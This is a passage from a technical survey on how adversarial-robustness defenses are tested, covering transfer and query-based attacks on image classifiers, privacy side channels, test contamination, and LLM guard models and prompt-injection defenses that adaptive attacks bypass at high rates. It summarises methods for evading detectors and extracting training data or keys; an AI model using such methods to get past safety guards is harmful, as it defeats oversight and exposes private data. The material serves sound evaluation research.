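| Feature Distillation | 39.4% | 75.7% | 45.1% | 41.6% | 39.9% | 39.7% |
| BaRT-4 | 44.5% | 73.3% | 52.5% | 46.2% | 45.7% | 44.3% |
| Distribution Classifier | 40.0% | 80.0% | 48.5% | 30.9% | 27.0% | 24.9% |
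| ADP | 38.5% | 73.1% | 41.2% | 22.7% | 17.6% | 14.7% |
| ECOC | 38.1% | 93.3% | 41.4% | 28.1% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| k-WTA | 38.5% | 77.5% | 33.9% | 18.5% | 14.9% | 13.5% |
| Odds | 61.7% | 89.7% | 75.8% | 61.1% | 58.8% | 57.8% |
| BUZz-8 | 89.2% | 99.3% | 97.1% | 94.7% | 94.2% | 92.6% |

On Fashion-MNIST, for four of the nine:

| Defense | No queries, all data | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
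| None | 35.1% | 47.5% | 13.5% | 10.7% | 11.4% | 11.1% |
| ComDefend | 41.1% | 59.8% | 22.4% | 18.7% | 19.0% | 18.5% |
| Odds | 36.6% | 54.0% | 16.0% | 11.2% | 11.1% | 13.5% |
| BaRT-4 | 50.0% | 54.2% | 35.9% | 36.5% | 38.3% | 38.4% |
| BUZz-8 | 90.3% | 99.0% | 94.3% | 93.0% | 92.3% | 92.0% |

The other five ended between 6.3% and 18.5% on Fashion-MNIST when the attacker had all the data.

These figures are probably closer to 100% minus the attack success rate than to robust accuracy in the usual sense. The undefended CIFAR-10 network labels only 92.78% of ordinary test pictures correctly, yet it stayed about 99% accurate under the weakest attacks, so the attacked pictures must have been mostly ones it already labeled correctly.

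Against the attacker with all the training data, seven of the nine defenses improved on the undefended network by less than 25 percentage points on each dataset. The exceptions were BUZz and Odds on CIFAR-10, and BUZz and BaRT on Fashion-MNIST. All of these improvements came with a loss of accuracy on unattacked images, about 17 points for BUZz-8 and 21 for Odds on CIFAR-10.

I would not put much weight on the 25-point line, because it moves with the undefended network.

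Odds scored one point lower on CIFAR-10 against the 100% attacker than against the 75% attacker, but the undefended network scored 13.3 points lower. Odds' improvement over the undefended network under this attack therefore rose from 19.6 to 31.9 points, which moved it above the line.

### Where less data protected the defender

On CIFAR-10, limiting the attacker's data helped the defenses a great deal. ComDefend stayed at 90.2% against an attacker with 500 pictures but fell to 35.9% against one with 25,000. Beyond half of the training set, more data made little difference to most defenses.

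On Fashion-MNIST, only the attacker with 1% of the training data was at a real disadvantage, and those 600 images were still enough to reduce the undefended network's accuracy to 47.5%. A quarter of the data was almost as effective as all of it. BaRT-4 did slightly better against attackers with more data. BUZz-8 held up on both datasets, however much data the attacker had.

The 1% column also shows that some black-box tests prove little. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) reports that many researchers have used Papernot and colleagues' attack to show that their defenses are robust, and it ran the attack itself with 150 seed pictures, including on a CIFAR-10 defense. Mahmood and colleagues' attacker had more than three times as many seeds and still failed on 79.3% of pictures when there was no defense, so a defense that survives such a test may have contributed nothing.

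Being able to query a defense can make up for missing training data. On Fashion-MNIST, an attacker with queries and a quarter of the training set did better than one with the whole set and no queries, against every system in the table except BUZz-8. On CIFAR-10, with the full training set, adding queries lowered k-WTA's score from 38.5% to 13.5%. Queries made almost no difference to Feature Distillation or BaRT-4.

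It is less clear that the surrogates learned anything about the components. With all the data, queries lowered ComDefend's score on Fashion-MNIST by 22.6 points and the undefended network's by 24.0. On CIFAR-10 the drops were 2.1 and 12.5 points. If the surrogate had learned much about the purifier from the labels, ComDefend should have lost more than the undefended network. Some of the benefit of querying may also come from the additional pictures, since the attacker without queries trained only on the originals.

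The curves don't isolate the effect of data overlap either. Four rounds turn 50,000 seeds into 400,000 labeled pictures and 500 seeds into 4,000, so the attacker with more data also made a hundred times as many queries. Every attacker's seeds came from the target's training set. A test of overlap would need a second attacker with the same number of pictures, none of which the builder had used. The trackpad digits suggest that this attacker might not do much worse, at least on an easy task.

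The attack that Mahmood and colleagues call adaptive adapts to a defense only through the labels the defense returns. The surrogate was the same small network every time, with no purifier or detector in it. The attacker also discarded every picture that Odds or BUZz rejected, because the surrogate had no label for a rejection. Those pictures show where the detector's boundary lies. Mahmood and colleagues leave open whether using them would help, so BUZz-8's 92.6% may overstate how well it defends. None of the nine defenses is a diffusion purifier. An attacker who combined queries with copies of the component could well do better than this one.

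### Searching with queries alone

An attacker can also work without a surrogate. The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), starts with a picture so heavily altered that the system already mislabels it, then reduces the alteration step by step while checking that the label stays wrong. The attacker needs no training data, and because every check queries the real component, the attack doesn't have to transfer from another model. But each picture requires new queries, whereas an attacker with a trained surrogate can attack any number of pictures without them.

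Mahmood and colleagues left out query-based attacks because earlier work had found that a little random noise in the input may be enough to stop them. Even fixed preprocessing can appear to stop them. In *From Attack to Defense* (2024), the Boundary Attack failed against median smoothing, JPEG compression and reduced bit depth, though none of these did much against SimBA, another query-based attack. According to the paper, the Boundary Attack stops as soon as an image crosses into another class, so a slight change sends it back. That makes sense only if the attacker was querying the model without the preprocessor. With the preprocessor in place, the attack would have continued until the defended system's label changed.

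### Recovering a preprocessing step

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, queried a system that combined a public ImageNet classifier with a common preprocessing step, such as cropping, resizing or compression. In the worst case, this step raised the average ℓ2 distance that a standard attack needed from 3.7 to 28.5.

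An attack that ignores the preprocessor is weaker because the preprocessor discards some of its changes. If the system crops a picture from 256 pixels across to 224, changes to the border are lost. An alteration spread evenly over the picture keeps only 224/256 of its ℓ2 length, so it has to be about 14% larger to have the same effect. In practice, attacks that ignored the crop needed alterations 8–16% larger.

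The same arithmetic works for resizing. Suppose an image is shrunk from 1,024 pixels across to 224 by keeping one pixel from each block. If an attack doesn't account for the resizing, its adversarial images should be about 4.6 times (1,024/224) as far from the originals. In Sitawarin and colleagues' results, the distance for the HopSkipJump attack rose from 3.6 to 16.5, a factor of 4.6.

An attacker who knows the preprocessor t can avoid the waste. He shrinks the picture himself, runs the attack at the small size to get an altered picture x′ₘ, and then looks for the full-size picture closest to the original that shrinks to the same thing:

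minimize ‖z − x‖₂² over z, with t(z) = x′ₘ

For resizing, this has an exact solution. With cropping, the method reduced the distance HopSkipJump needed to 3.6, the same as with no preprocessor. Rounding and JPEG compression don't allow this approach, so Sitawarin and colleagues instead pass each trial picture through the preprocessor before sending it, which concentrates the queries on changes that survive preprocessing.

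The attacker first has to find out which preprocessor the system uses. Sitawarin and colleagues could often identify a common one with a few hundred queries, and an attacker only has to do this once, however many pictures he attacks. They conclude that learning the preprocessing matters more than having an efficient attack, since even their least efficient preprocessor-aware attack beat all the unaware ones.

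This leak helps attackers evade the defense but doesn't expose anyone's data. It may not extend far to trained purifiers. A label from a 1,000-class model contains at most about 10 bits, so 300 labels contain at most about 3,000 bits. That is enough to identify a crop size from a list, but far too little to specify a network's weights. If the builder downloaded a well-known purifier, however, the attacker may only need to work out which one.

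*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* similarly found that most defenses protecting the resizing step were ineffective against a query-based attack on the resizer, its defense and the classifier together. Attackers without queries can prepare for several preprocessors at once. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) added preprocessing transformations while crafting attacks on face recognition, and the attacks transferred better across seven face detectors. However, the alterations were very large, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 12.50 decibels. If the paper uses the standard formula, that is a typical change of about 24% of the pixel range.

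### Filters that expose data

Components can also leak information about people. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular example was in the training set. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) shows that the parts around a model can make this far easier than it would be with the model alone.

The clearest case is a filter that removes duplicates from the training data. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether picture x is in the training set and can add one picture to it. He submits a copy of x with a wrong label. If x is already there, the filter finds two copies and deletes both. If it isn't, the mislabeled copy stays and the model learns it. The attacker then queries the trained model on x, and if it shows no sign of having learned the wrong label, x was probably in the data.

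On CIFAR-10, this attack identified 98.0% of the members while misidentifying 0.01% of the non-members as members. A standard attack that inserted nothing identified 2.7% of the members. When the filter kept one copy from each set of duplicates, the new attack's rate fell to 40.9%, because the copy it kept was sometimes the mislabeled one.

Filters that block a language model's output when it repeats training text word for word have a similar weakness. An attacker can guess a piece of training text and steer the model towards producing it. If the model outputs the text, the guess was wrong, because the filter would have blocked real training text. Debenedetti and colleagues used this method to work out the cutoff date of the training data for GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and to extract private cryptographic keys from the training set of a public language model. The method works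 even if the model hasn't memorized the keys, because the filter checks the output against the training set.

Some detectors of adversarial examples can also leak users' queries. They compare each query with earlier ones, including those of other users, to catch an attacker who spreads queries over many accounts. An attacker can exploit this comparison by sending carefully chosen inputs to find out what other people have asked. A detector that judges each input separately keeps no record of queries that could leak this way.

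All of these leaks expose private data, but none directly helps an attacker fool the model. A preprocessor built from private training data might expose data and also help the attacker fool the model. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of tokenizers, which split text into pieces for a language model and take their vocabulary from training text. GPT-2's vocabulary contains individual Reddit usernames. An attacker who recovered such a vocabulary would learn something about the training data and about how the system processes input.

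### Membership and robust training

Training a model to resist adversarial examples can make its training data easier to identify. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested six robust training methods, and all six made membership inference more successful than against an ordinarily trained model. The leakage depended on the model's capacity, the perturbation budget used in training, and how well the model's robustness carried over to new pictures.

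The last of these suggests a simple explanation. Robust training rewards a network for keeping the right label throughout the neighborhood of each training picture, and it may do this much less reliably around pictures it has never seen. Suppose an attacker calls a picture a member whenever its label survives an attack. If half of the pictures he tests are members, his accuracy is

1/2 + (r_train − r_test)/2

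where r_train and r_test are the robust accuracies on training pictures and on new ones. With made-up values of 90% and 50%, he is right 70% of the time. An ordinary classifier that labels 99% of its training pictures and 94% of new ones correctly would give him only 52.5% if he went by whether the plain label was right.

Song and Mittal (2020) argue in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* that earlier tests could severely underestimate leakage, because they relied on trained neural networks to guess which examples were in the training data and reported only averages. An average can hide a few people whose pictures are very easy to identify as training data.

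This leak is much less useful for evasion. An attacker could learn from it which of the pictures he already has were in the builder's training set, and use them to train a surrogate on data that overlaps more with the builder's, but that overlap seems to add little to transfer.

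## When a component has already seen the test material

The gap in robustness that exposes training pictures to membership inference can also inflate a defense's score, if the test includes some of those pictures. Suppose a defended system has a robust accuracy of 90% on pictures its purifier trained on and 50% on pictures the purifier has never seen. If a share c of the test pictures comes from the training set, the tester measures

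(1 − c) · 50% + c · 90%

With c at 10%, the builder gets a result of 54% and claims it for new pictures, where the true figure is 50%. A small leak changes the result little unless the gap between results on seen and unseen pictures is wide.

### Test pictures in the training data

A builder can leak test images into a defense without knowing it, for example by downloading a pretrained diffusion model with an unpublished training set. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), which classifies the ways test data can reach language models, notes that for closed models it is often unknown whether the training and test data overlap.

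Experiments on language models give a rough idea of how much seeing the test material can raise scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on different datasets and tested each version on six benchmarks. The average score was 42.47% with 15,000 clean examples and 53.27% with a slightly smaller set that included three copies of every benchmark question. With 1.2 million clean examples, it was 61.18%. Including the benchmark questions therefore produced more than half the gain that came from using 80 times as much clean data.

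Other experiments found weaker or less lasting effects. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted benchmark questions and their answers into a model's training data between 4 and 144 times. The effect grew with the number of repetitions but could disappear as training continued. *Gaperon* (2025) continued training a language model on test data and found smaller gains than expected, perhaps because the rest of the training data limited overfitting.

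These language models were trained on the answers as well as the questions. A purifier usually trains on pictures without labels, so it can't memorize answers, though it may learn to restore particular pictures unusually well. We therefore can't use the language-model figures to estimate how much a leak would raise a purifier's robust accuracy.

To repair the test, the builder has to remove the test pictures and their near-duplicates from the training data of every component, including any pretrained network. If that is impossible, the tester can collect new pictures after training ends.

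Even a clean split may not support a broad claim. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) defines "exact" contamination as training on copies of test examples and "domain-level" contamination as training on examples from roughly the same distribution, such as another random part of the same benchmark. By the second definition, nearly every test on CIFAR-10 is contaminated. Domain-level contamination is acceptable if the builder claims robustness only on more pictures from the same source, but not if the claim covers whatever users might send.

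### Detectors trained on the attack that tests them

A detector may have been trained on the attack used in the test even if it has seen none of the test pictures. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector to the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier. They trained it on 45,000 pictures and an adversarial version of each, then tested it on new pictures, using the same attack method against the same classifier.

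Half of the test inputs were adversarial, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The detector was more than 80% accurate against every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate against those that reduced it below 10%. These figures measure how well a detector recognizes an attack it was trained on. Showing that it detects adversarial examples in general requires testing it on other attacks.

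Metzen and colleagues also ran such tests, and the table shows the accuracy of detectors on ten classes of ImageNet photographs. The "fast" attack takes one gradient step, the "iterative" attack takes several smaller ones, and DeepFool moves a photograph towards the nearest boundary between labels.

| Detector trained on | Tested on fast | Iterative, ℓ∞ | Iterative, ℓ2 | DeepFool, ℓ2 | DeepFool, ℓ∞ |
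|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 89% | 84% | 66% | 61% | 80% |
| Iterative, ℓ∞ | 88% | 87% | 74% | 66% | 83% |
| Iterative, ℓ2 | 63% | 61% | 90% | 78% | 69% |
| DeepFool, ℓ2 | 84% | 81% | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| DeepFool, ℓ∞ | 89% | 89% | 87% | 81% | 91% |

The detectors average 88% accuracy when the training and test attacks match and 78% when they differ. Since guessing gives 50%, they lose more than a quarter of their advantage over chance. The drop varies widely with the training attack. The detector trained on the iterative ℓ2 attack falls from 90% to 61% on the ℓ∞ version, while the one trained on DeepFool with an ℓ∞ limit does well on every attack tested. On CIFAR-10, however, detectors trained on DeepFool generalized poorly, so a builder can't assume that one attack is always the best to train on.

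The fix is to leave whole attack methods out of the detector's training and test it on those methods. Using the same classifier in training and testing is less of a problem, because a real attacker will also attack that classifier. Sharing the classifier becomes a problem if the builder plans to retrain it or claims the detector will work with other classifiers.

### A fixed attacker and one that adapts

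Holding out an attack method still leaves the detector facing attacks that ignore it. Metzen and colleagues therefore distinguish a static adversary, who has access only to the classifier, from a dynamic one, who also has the detector and its gradient. The dynamic adversary repeatedly moves the picture in the direction

(1 − σ) · sign(∇L_classifier) + σ · sign(∇L_detector)

The first loss grows as the classifier gets the label more wrong, and the second grows as the detector rates the picture as more likely to be normal. The setting σ, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight the attacker gives each loss.

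On CIFAR-10, with a budget of only 1/255 and σ at 0.3 or 0.4, this attack reduced an ordinary detector to close to chance and the classifier to below 30% accuracy. Metzen and colleagues then trained another detector against the dynamic adversary, recomputing the attacks throughout training, and its accuracy stayed above 70% for every σ.

But the 70% comes from the attack that the second detector trained on, so the original problem recurs with that detector. A different adaptive attack might do better. No stored collection of attacks can show whether one would, because an attack tailored to a detector can only be made after the detector exists.

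### Ten detectors against three attackers

Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection schemes, including Metzen and colleagues' ordinary detector. They used their own ℓ2 attack, aimed at a chosen wrong label, on CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits). They tried defense-blind, grey-box and white-box attacks.

In the table, "caught" is the share of adversarial pictures the detector rejected, "false" is the share of normal pictures it rejected, and "distance" is the average ℓ2 size of the alteration. Without a defense, the white-box distance on MNIST was 2.05. A dash means there is no separate reported result, usually because a weaker attacker had already succeeded or the defense had failed on that dataset.

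| How the scheme works | Defense-blind attacker | Grey-box attacker | White-box attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier | MNIST: 98.5% caught. CIFAR-10: 70% caught, 40% false | MNIST: 98% succeed, distance 5.3 | MNIST: 100% succeed, distance 2.26 |
| Trains a separate network on pictures | MNIST: 98% caught. CIFAR-10: 70% caught, 40% false | MNIST: same result as above | MNIST: 100% succeed, distance 2.31 |
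| Trains a network on inner layers (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10: 81% caught, 28% false | MNIST: 84% succeed, or 98% with larger changes | CIFAR-10: distance rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Checks the picture's minor components | MNIST: detects attacks. CIFAR-10: finds no difference | – | MNIST: evaded |
| Classifies from the main components only | – | – | MNIST: less robust than an ordinary undefended network |
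| Checks components of inner layers | MNIST: 62% caught, 37% false. CIFAR-10: 56% caught, 40% false | – | – |
| Compares whole sets of pictures | Misses sets of 100 on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | – | – |
| Measures closeness to training pictures | MNIST: detects attacks. CIFAR-10: fails | MNIST: same distance as white-box | MNIST: distance 3.81 |
| Switches off random parts of the network (dropout) | MNIST: 75% caught. CIFAR-10: 95% caught | MNIST: 90% succeed, or 98% at distance 4.23 | 98% succeed. Distance 3.68 on MNIST, 1.1 on CIFAR-10 |
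| Blurs the picture | MNIST: corrects 80% of low-confidence attacks | – | Distance doesn't increase |

Gong and colleagues' detector (second row) stopped nearly every defense-blind attack on MNIST but no white-box attack. The scheme in the first row had similar results. Both were trained on Carlini and Wagner's attack, and their high defense-blind scores on MNIST are for that same attack.

Familiarity with the test material didn't make a detector reliable on CIFAR-10 either. Metzen and colleagues' detector had caught 99% of simple attacks. When Carlini and Wagner trained the detector against their stronger attack, the best version they could produce caught 81% of attacks and rejected 28% of normal images. They recommend reporting the percentage of attacks a detector catches when it rejects 1% of normal inputs.

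In the grey-box tests, the attacker and defender shared no training data. For the first three schemes, each trained on a separate half of the data. For the scheme that measures closeness to training pictures, the defender had 95% of the training set and the attacker had the other 5%. The attacks still succeeded, so the attacker didn't need the defender's pictures. Carlini and Wagner didn't repeat these attacks with shared pictures, so the results don't show how much overlap would have helped the attacker.

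The distances are a reason for some caution, because the first grey-box attack needed 5.3, and Carlini and Wagner say people begin to notice the changes to a digit at 3.81. But a transfer attack on the undefended classifier needed 5.1, so the detector made the attack only slightly harder.

Dropout held up best. On CIFAR-10, the white-box attacker had to make changes about five times as large to defeat it, though a person still couldn't see them.

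The scheme that checks minor components worked on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10. It worked on MNIST because pixels near the border of a digit picture are almost always exactly zero, and the attack changed them. This is a quirk of MNIST, and there was no such difference to detect in CIFAR-10. Testing on new MNIST digits wouldn't have exposed the problem, because they have the same empty borders.

### Guard models and whole datasets

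Guard models can also learn the quirks of a prompt collection. Builders often train them on several public collections of harmful and harmless prompts, then test them on other prompts from the same collections. The test measures how well the guard handles prompts similar to its training data, but builders may present the result as its performance against attacks in general.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the difference using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The guards were simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. For each dataset, Fomin trained a guard on the other 17 and tested it on that one. The main metric was the AUC, the chance that a guard scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

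Guards built on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 with the usual random splits, but only 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. The chance of ranking a positive example below a negative one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For three other language models, the AUC was at least 0.998 with random splits and fell to 0.920, 0.845 and 0.829 with whole datasets held out.

Six of the datasets came with official test sets. For each, the table compares the Llama guard's accuracy on the official test set with its accuracy when training included nothing from that dataset.

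| Dataset | Harmful prompts | Official test set | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different samples, so small differences between them mean little, but sampling is unlikely to explain gaps of 17 to 25 points. An official split kept exact copies of the first four tests' examples out of the training data, but these were still not good tests of new material.

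Fomin suggests that guards partly learn to recognize the dataset. For example, Enron contains only harmless emails, so a guard can do well on it by treating anything formatted like an Enron email as safe. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from features of the language model's activations 96.6% of the time. But removing the 14 features Fomin identified as shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap. Holding out a dataset can also remove the only training examples of a certain kind of attack, which would lower the score even if the guard used no shortcuts.

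The pooled AUC ranks scores from guards trained on different data against one another, and Fomin reports that the best threshold varies widely between them. Some of the fall to 0.912 may therefore come from combining scores on different scales. The accuracies for single datasets don't have this problem, but they depend on one fixed threshold.

Some held-out tests show no drop. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector for attempts to extract a language model's hidden instructions. Its designers left out each of four attack families in turn, and the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false positives. This is a much better result than Fomin's guards achieved.

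The detector's designers held out whole families of attacks but split the harmless prompts at random. A detector that had learned to recognize harmless prompts from the same sources, and to reject everything else, could also get a nearly perfect score. All four attack families also share the same goal, so a held-out family may still resemble the others. To test the detector on unfamiliar prompts of both kinds, the designers would also need to hold out whole sources of harmless prompts.

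Some other recent designs separate training and test sources more strictly. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) kept nine datasets out of training, including several of harmless prompts, and removed duplicates within and across datasets. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) used three collections of harmful prompts only for testing.

Checking for copied text is a weaker safeguard. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) searched the training data of a guard called Tri-Guard for sequences from two test benchmarks and found no overlap at lengths of 10 or 13. This is good evidence against verbatim copying, but little evidence against paraphrasing or what *Benchmark Contamination* calls distributional contamination, where the test items are new but follow a pattern that is very familiar from training.

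### Newly written prompts

A tester who can't see a guard's training data can test the guard on newly written prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public guard models on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model on the published prompts, scored 91.0% on those and 33.8% on the new ones.

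Much of the drop for some guards, however, comes from the mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guard that lets almost everything through will score worse on the new set even if its behavior hasn't changed. The last column below corrects for this by applying each guard's overall accuracy on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts to the mix in the new set.

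| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Expected on the new mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 83% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 79% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 78% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 37% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 51% |
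| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B appeared to drop 26 points, but its low score on the new prompts was about what its usual record would predict. The three guards with the best public scores still fell 31 to 49 points short of their expected scores, far more than the margin of error of about 8 points.

These remaining gaps don't prove that the guards trained on the benchmarks. Young wrote the new prompts to be harder to recognize, so any guard might do worse on them. Young acknowledges that contamination is unproven and that unfamiliar styles or real differences in ability could explain the results. New prompts matched to the public ones in style and difficulty would make it much easier to tell memorization from difficulty.

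### "The Attacker Moves Second"

These guard tests all use fixed prompts, so they don't measure what happens when an attacker adapts to the guard. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 defenses for language models. Some are meant to stop users from obtaining harmful content, and others to stop hidden instructions in emails or web pages from taking over the model. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

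| Defense | Approach | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Changes the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Changes the prompt | Above 95% |
| RPO | Changes the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI | Adds a detector | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Adds a detector | Above 90% |
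| Model Armor | Adds a detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Adds a detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Uses a hidden check | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Uses a hidden check | 95% |

For MetaSecAlign, the attack success rate rose from a reported 2% on fixed attacks to 96%. Nasr and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching themselves and measured success rates as low as 1%, so a different implementation can't explain the increase for those two defenses. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants, who eventually defeated every defense they faced. On a selected subset of these tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively succeeded 100%.

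The figures aren't a ranking, since the benchmarks and attackers varied. The attackers also had a lot of compute, and those facing detectors could see the detector's confidence score, which many real services would hide. The results for MELON give some idea of how much knowing the design helps an attacker. An attacker who didn't know about the defense already succeeded 76% of the time, and full knowledge raised that to 95%.

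It is harder to tell how much contaminated tests lowered the original figures. Nasr and colleagues point out that many defenses are designed using known attacks and then rely on generalizing to new ones, which creates a high risk of overfitting. But they didn't test the defenses on unfamiliar fixed prompts, so a defense's failure could reflect overfitting, a lack of protection against adaptive attackers, or both.

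Fomin's results partly fill the gap for two of the detectors. On fixed prompts, PromptGuard 2 caught 37.3% of instructions hidden in outside material and Protect AI's detector caught about 8%, so an attacker may not need to adapt much to get past either. Testing on held-out datasets could have revealed this weakness without any adaptive attack, but, as Fomin notes, a good score would not have shown that the detectors were secure.

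### Guards built on the same pretrained model

A guard and its target can also share a pretrained network, so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose the target complies with 10% of harmful prompts and the guard misses 20%. If their errors are independent, 2% of harmful prompts get past both. If the guard misses every prompt that the target complies with, 10% do. The guard and target would get the same separate scores in both cases.

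There is some evidence that a guard's errors depend on its pretrained network. Fomin's guards caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a held-out dataset, when they read activations from Llama-3.1-8B, but none when they read them from Qwen-3.5-2B. Fomin didn't measure whether the language models would have complied with the prompts their guards missed, so this doesn't establish that the guards and the language models fail on the same prompts.

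Young found that guard models can also behave like general assistants. Nemotron-Safety-8B wrote an ordinary reply instead of a safety label in 13.6% of cases, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did so in 11.1%. Young suspects this comes from their original training as assistants, but the experiment didn't test this.

Using a different pretrained network may not help much against a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues tested three detectors (Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard), all fine-tuned from BERT-type networks, a much smaller and older kind of language model than the ones they protected. Adaptive attacks still got past both the detector and the language model between 71% and more than 90% of the time.

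## Choosing the attacker's data and designing the test

A score is valid for new inputs if no component was trained on the test pictures. The tester still has to decide which pictures the attacker may train on. This choice hardly matters against a white-box attacker, but an attacker who has to build a copy of the defense needs pictures to train it on.

### The case for giving the attacker the data

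In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key becomes public. *Sitatapatra* (2019), which describes a way to build such keys into image networks, adopts this principle. Many people know a system's design, and it is hard to change after a leak, whereas a key is usually quick to change. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to adversarial examples and say it isn't reasonable to assume that a defense algorithm will stay secret, even if the attacker doesn't have the weights.

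Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't settle whether training data is part of the design, which the tester should reveal to the attacker, or part of the key, which the builder may keep secret.

When the training data is public, the test should assume that the attacker has it. Anyone can download CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so once a builder names one of them in a paper, an attacker can get the data. Some defenses that rely on a secret already make this assumption. For example, *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) keeps a key secret but assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, can observe the classifier's outputs and has the training and test data.

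Deciding whether to give the attacker private data is harder. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Random noise drawn fresh for every input qualifies, but a fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

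Training data is hard to replace if it leaks. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a key to transform each picture before it reaches the classifier. If the key leaks, the builder has to retrain the classifier with a new key, which is slow, but can reuse the training pictures. If the pictures are the secret, the builder needs new ones. A hospital, for example, would have to gather another set of scans, which would come from the same machines and the same kinds of patients as the leaked ones. A purifier that an attacker trained on the leaked scans might therefore still be a good stand-in for one trained on the new scans.

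Attackers can also extract information about the training data from the model itself. Membership inference can show which of an attacker's pictures the builder trained on, and model inversion tries to reconstruct representative training data from the model's outputs. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, suggest that attackers could use model inversion to get better data for their surrogates, even if the recovered pictures are unrecognizable, but they didn't test the idea. They also warn that such methods can take at least 4 million queries for a CIFAR-10 model, so limiting queries gives a builder some protection.

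Nobody can calculate how much protection secret data gives. A builder can work out how long it would take to try all 2¹²⁸ values of a random 128-bit key, but the protection from a secret picture collection depends on how well the nearest substitute works for an attacker. Only an experiment can show that, and the answer can change when someone publishes a similar collection.

So the case for giving the attacker the training data is very strong when that data is public. Private data is a weak secret for the builder to rely on, but keeping it from the attacker may still offer some protection.

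### Do real attackers have it?

Richards and colleagues object that many real attackers have no data resembling the defender's. They describe a hospital that estimates patients' pain from their facial expressions. A patient seeking drugs has a reason to fool the system, but he can't query it from outside and has never seen its training pictures. He could collect pictures of his own, but medical definitions of pain vary so much that he probably wouldn't know which labels the hospital uses. Malware authors face a similar problem, because antivirus products sort malware into very different families and keep changing them. In both cases a failed attempt may alert the defender, so Richards and colleagues assume that the attacker gets only one attempt.

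This is a good argument for withholding the exact training pictures, but not for assuming the attacker has no data, since the attacker in their threat model builds his own collection. The unknown labels may also matter less when the secret part is a purifier, because many purifiers train on unlabeled pictures. The patient could copy one without knowing how the hospital grades pain, though he would still need a stand-in for the classifier.

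Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, make the objection more general, arguing that most papers on defenses study abstract games with little connection to any real security problem. They want each threat model to come from a real system. One of their examples is a filter that stops people from posting intimate pictures of someone else on social media. They say it may be unrealistic to assume that this attacker has full knowledge of the training set and the model. The site might even ban him after his first attempt.

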